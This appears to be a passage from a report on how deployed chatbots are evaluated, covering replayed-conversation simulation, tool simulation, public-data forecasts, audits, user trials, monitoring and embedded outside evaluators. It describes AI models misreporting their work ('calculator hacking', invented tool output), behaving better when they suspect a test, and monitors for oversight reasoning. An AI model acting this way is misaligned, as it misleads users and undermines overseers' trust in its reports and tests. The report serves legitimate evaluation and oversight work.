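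The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. To find out why the forecast was wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 generate new answers to its own users' conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test software and ChatGPT's, and much less from the use of older conversations. If the two environments had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since changed the software it thinks was responsible.

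The search for new failures has succeeded once, in hindsight. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and simulating that release would have revealed it beforehand. This is limited evidence that the search would find other failures, because it is a single case and the failure was fairly common.

### Tools, and whether the model notices

An agent is harder to simulate because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model delete files or send messages on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its staff had used Codex.

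The simulator, GPT-5.4, could use the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another copy of GPT-5.4 was then given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean the second copy could not tell them apart.

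This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic, at least to the model that produced them. But a plausible response can still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a file was deleted when the real system would have blocked the deletion, the rest of the session may go differently.

Models also seem much less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test than they are a conventional test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work, the model classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations. Many of the conventional tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. A separate monitor checked for reasoning about how the model was being overseen. It found this in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and between 0.8% and 76% of conventional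 tests, depending on the test.

This is the method's clearest advantage, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. AISI worried about this with GPT-6 Astra in its hacking simulation.

### How many replies does it take?

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of replies, the chance that *n* independent replies contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs this to be 5%, which gives

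*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies, *n* is 29,956, or about 30,000.

Seeing a failure is easier than measuring its rate. A tester who finds three failures in 30,000 replies knows only that the true rate is probably between one in 48,000 and one in 3,400. The scoring also has to be very accurate. If a model grades the replies and wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, a person will have to separate about 30 false alarms from the three real failures.

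Simulations are likely to miss very rare disasters, since a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If a failure happens once in 10,000 conversations, but only in the 1% that concern medicine, its rate among those is one in 100, and a sample of 300 of them has about a 95% chance of including it. But this works only if the tester already knows which conversations are risky, and a new ability may cause failures in situations that no old conversation contains.

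### Can public conversations replace private ones?

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats without identifying details. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

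The predictions were rough but informative. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, again on a logarithmic scale, and 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the three models in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

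It was a poor substitute where tools matter. For six agent-related failures, such as inventing a tool's output, errors were about 37 times larger than for other failures. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a greeting.

An outsider would probably do somewhat worse than OpenAI did. OpenAI's graders could read the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. Hiding it from the graders, however, raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. OpenAI also ran the test with its full safety software in place, while a researcher who sends WildChat messages through the API would miss whatever exists only in the app.

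The same method can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether anything in each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models also covered by Petri, Anthropic's automated test for dangerous behaviour, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Nobody has yet checked predictions based on WildChat against another company's private data.

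### Auditing through the website

An outsider can find out what the finished product does by using it. The tester sets up accounts that resemble those of the users in question and applies the controls described earlier, such as starting a new chat for each question and asking each question several times.

A tester can compare two accounts that differ in only one respect to see what that difference does. For example, one account could contain a saved note about a child's kidney problem. If the tester asks about ibuprofen from each account and gets a warning only in the one with the note, memory is probably working as the company intends.

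Wang and colleagues describe automated audits as brittle and hard to reproduce. A redesigned page may stop the auditing software from working. Human testers are slower, but they see what a user sees, including delays, buttons and warnings that the software may strip out. They can also continue a conversation sensibly when the chatbot does something unexpected.

Both kinds of audit are subject to the rate limits and terms of service described earlier, so they usually miss rare failures. They also can't show which part of the product caused a change.

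### Trials with users

The Oxford trial showed why some questions require a study of users. Weidinger and colleagues give misinformation as another example. Researchers can check whether a chatbot's claim is true by reading it, but they have to study people to learn whether they believe it, and the wider systems that carry it to learn how it spreads.

A trial of a consumer app could follow the Oxford plan but use the app instead of the research chat window. Researchers would also have to record any updates that reached participants during the trial, because an update could leave two people in the same group using different products.

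Trials are good at measuring common effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of correct decisions, researchers need about 1,500 people in each group. They would learn almost nothing from a trial that size about a harm that affects one user in 10,000. They also can't ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot they know may make them worse, and invented scenarios may not produce the same behaviour as real crises.

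Most trials are also too short to observe how a relationship with a chatbot develops over months, and Weidinger and colleagues call for longer studies. A company could run these more easily than a university, because it already assigns users to different versions in A/B tests. But the GPT-4o case shows that the company has to measure more than whether users like each version.

### Monitoring after release

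To catch harms that appear only in wide use, a company can investigate complaints and grade a random sample of real conversations each week, as in the last step of deployment simulation. In OpenAI's weekly counts, failure rates often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, so a single week's figure is a poor summary of a product. System-prompt updates may explain part of the variation.

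Complaints can reveal a problem that no grader was looking for. They don't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem and didn't report it. They are most useful when they lead to better tests. Weidinger and colleagues describe how an American database of incidents with medical devices revealed failures linked to race, which led to new guidance on whom to include in trials. For AI, they suggest that if monitoring shows that users often misunderstand working code, developers could start testing whether the code is readable.

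Outsiders can collect complaints, but only the company can draw a random sample of conversations, so the public has to rely on the company's account of the results.

### Evaluators inside the company

Independent researchers working inside the company can check that account. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit these *embedded evaluators*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

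Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team's six members have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

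OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Their tasks are narrower:

- **Apollo Research**, a safety research organisation, has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
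- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess its monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

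Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but sees the terms as a retreat from employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

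In OpenAI's first assessments, these evaluators concentrate on models during training and internal use rather than on the deployed product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this focus, arguing that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

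That last question matters to customers too, and an embedded evaluator is well placed to answer it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. A company might claim that a filter checks every request about pathogens made in its app. An evaluator with the source code and the logs could find out whether it does, while someone using the app could only collect examples.

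### Access to the layers in between

A less ambitious proposal is to let researchers change one part of the product at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that neither the API nor the website shows the layers between them, such as model selection, retrieval, personalisation and the processing of replies.

Suppose the app gives a wrong dose in 6% of replies and the API in 3%. If the app had one switch for web search and another for the system prompt, a researcher could test all four combinations. If turning off search alone brings the rate down to 3%, search is probably the cause. If the rate falls only when both are off, either one may be enough to cause the errors, and the company would have to fix both. Ten switches would give 1,024 combinations, so researchers would have to choose which ones to test.

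Even without switches, a company could give approved researchers a record of which model wrote each reply, which filters ran and what the search returned. That would settle many doubts about earlier comparisons, including whether ChatGPT passed GPT-4o's sensitive conversations to GPT-5.

Researchers would need to check that this special access matches the real product. Wang and colleagues cite work on social media platforms which found that companies may give researchers data that does not match what users see. A small audit through the website would be a useful check.

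### Privacy, security and independence

The most realistic tests use private conversations, whose details can identify someone even without a name. OpenAI used only chats from people who allow it to use their data for improving models, and published only totals. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect people but may also remove some of the most sensitive conversations, so the forecasts apply only to the rest. Anthropic gives METR no customer data, so the outsiders with the deepest access to Claude can't read its conversations with users.

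Companies also worry about leaks to attackers and competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies. It also reports that METR's team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. These precautions are reasonable, but evaluators may need the same information to judge a risk. NDTV cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

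The terms can leave gaps in a report even when the company doesn't suppress a conclusion. Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its findings. Readers would then know that something is missing, which is much better than not knowing, but they couldn't judge how important it was.

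Independence is the hardest problem, because the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Most importantly, banks don't choose their examiners. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Anthropic pays for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Public funding and a legal right of access would remove much of the conflict, but users' conversations would still need protection.

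### What every evaluation should report

Besides the version, settings, dates and replies listed earlier, any evaluation should state:

- whether it tested a pretrained model, an underlying model, an API endpoint or a product
- how the testers reached it: through an API, by hand or by software on a website, or inside the company
- which parts were simulated or differed from what users get
- what the company withheld from the testers or removed from their report
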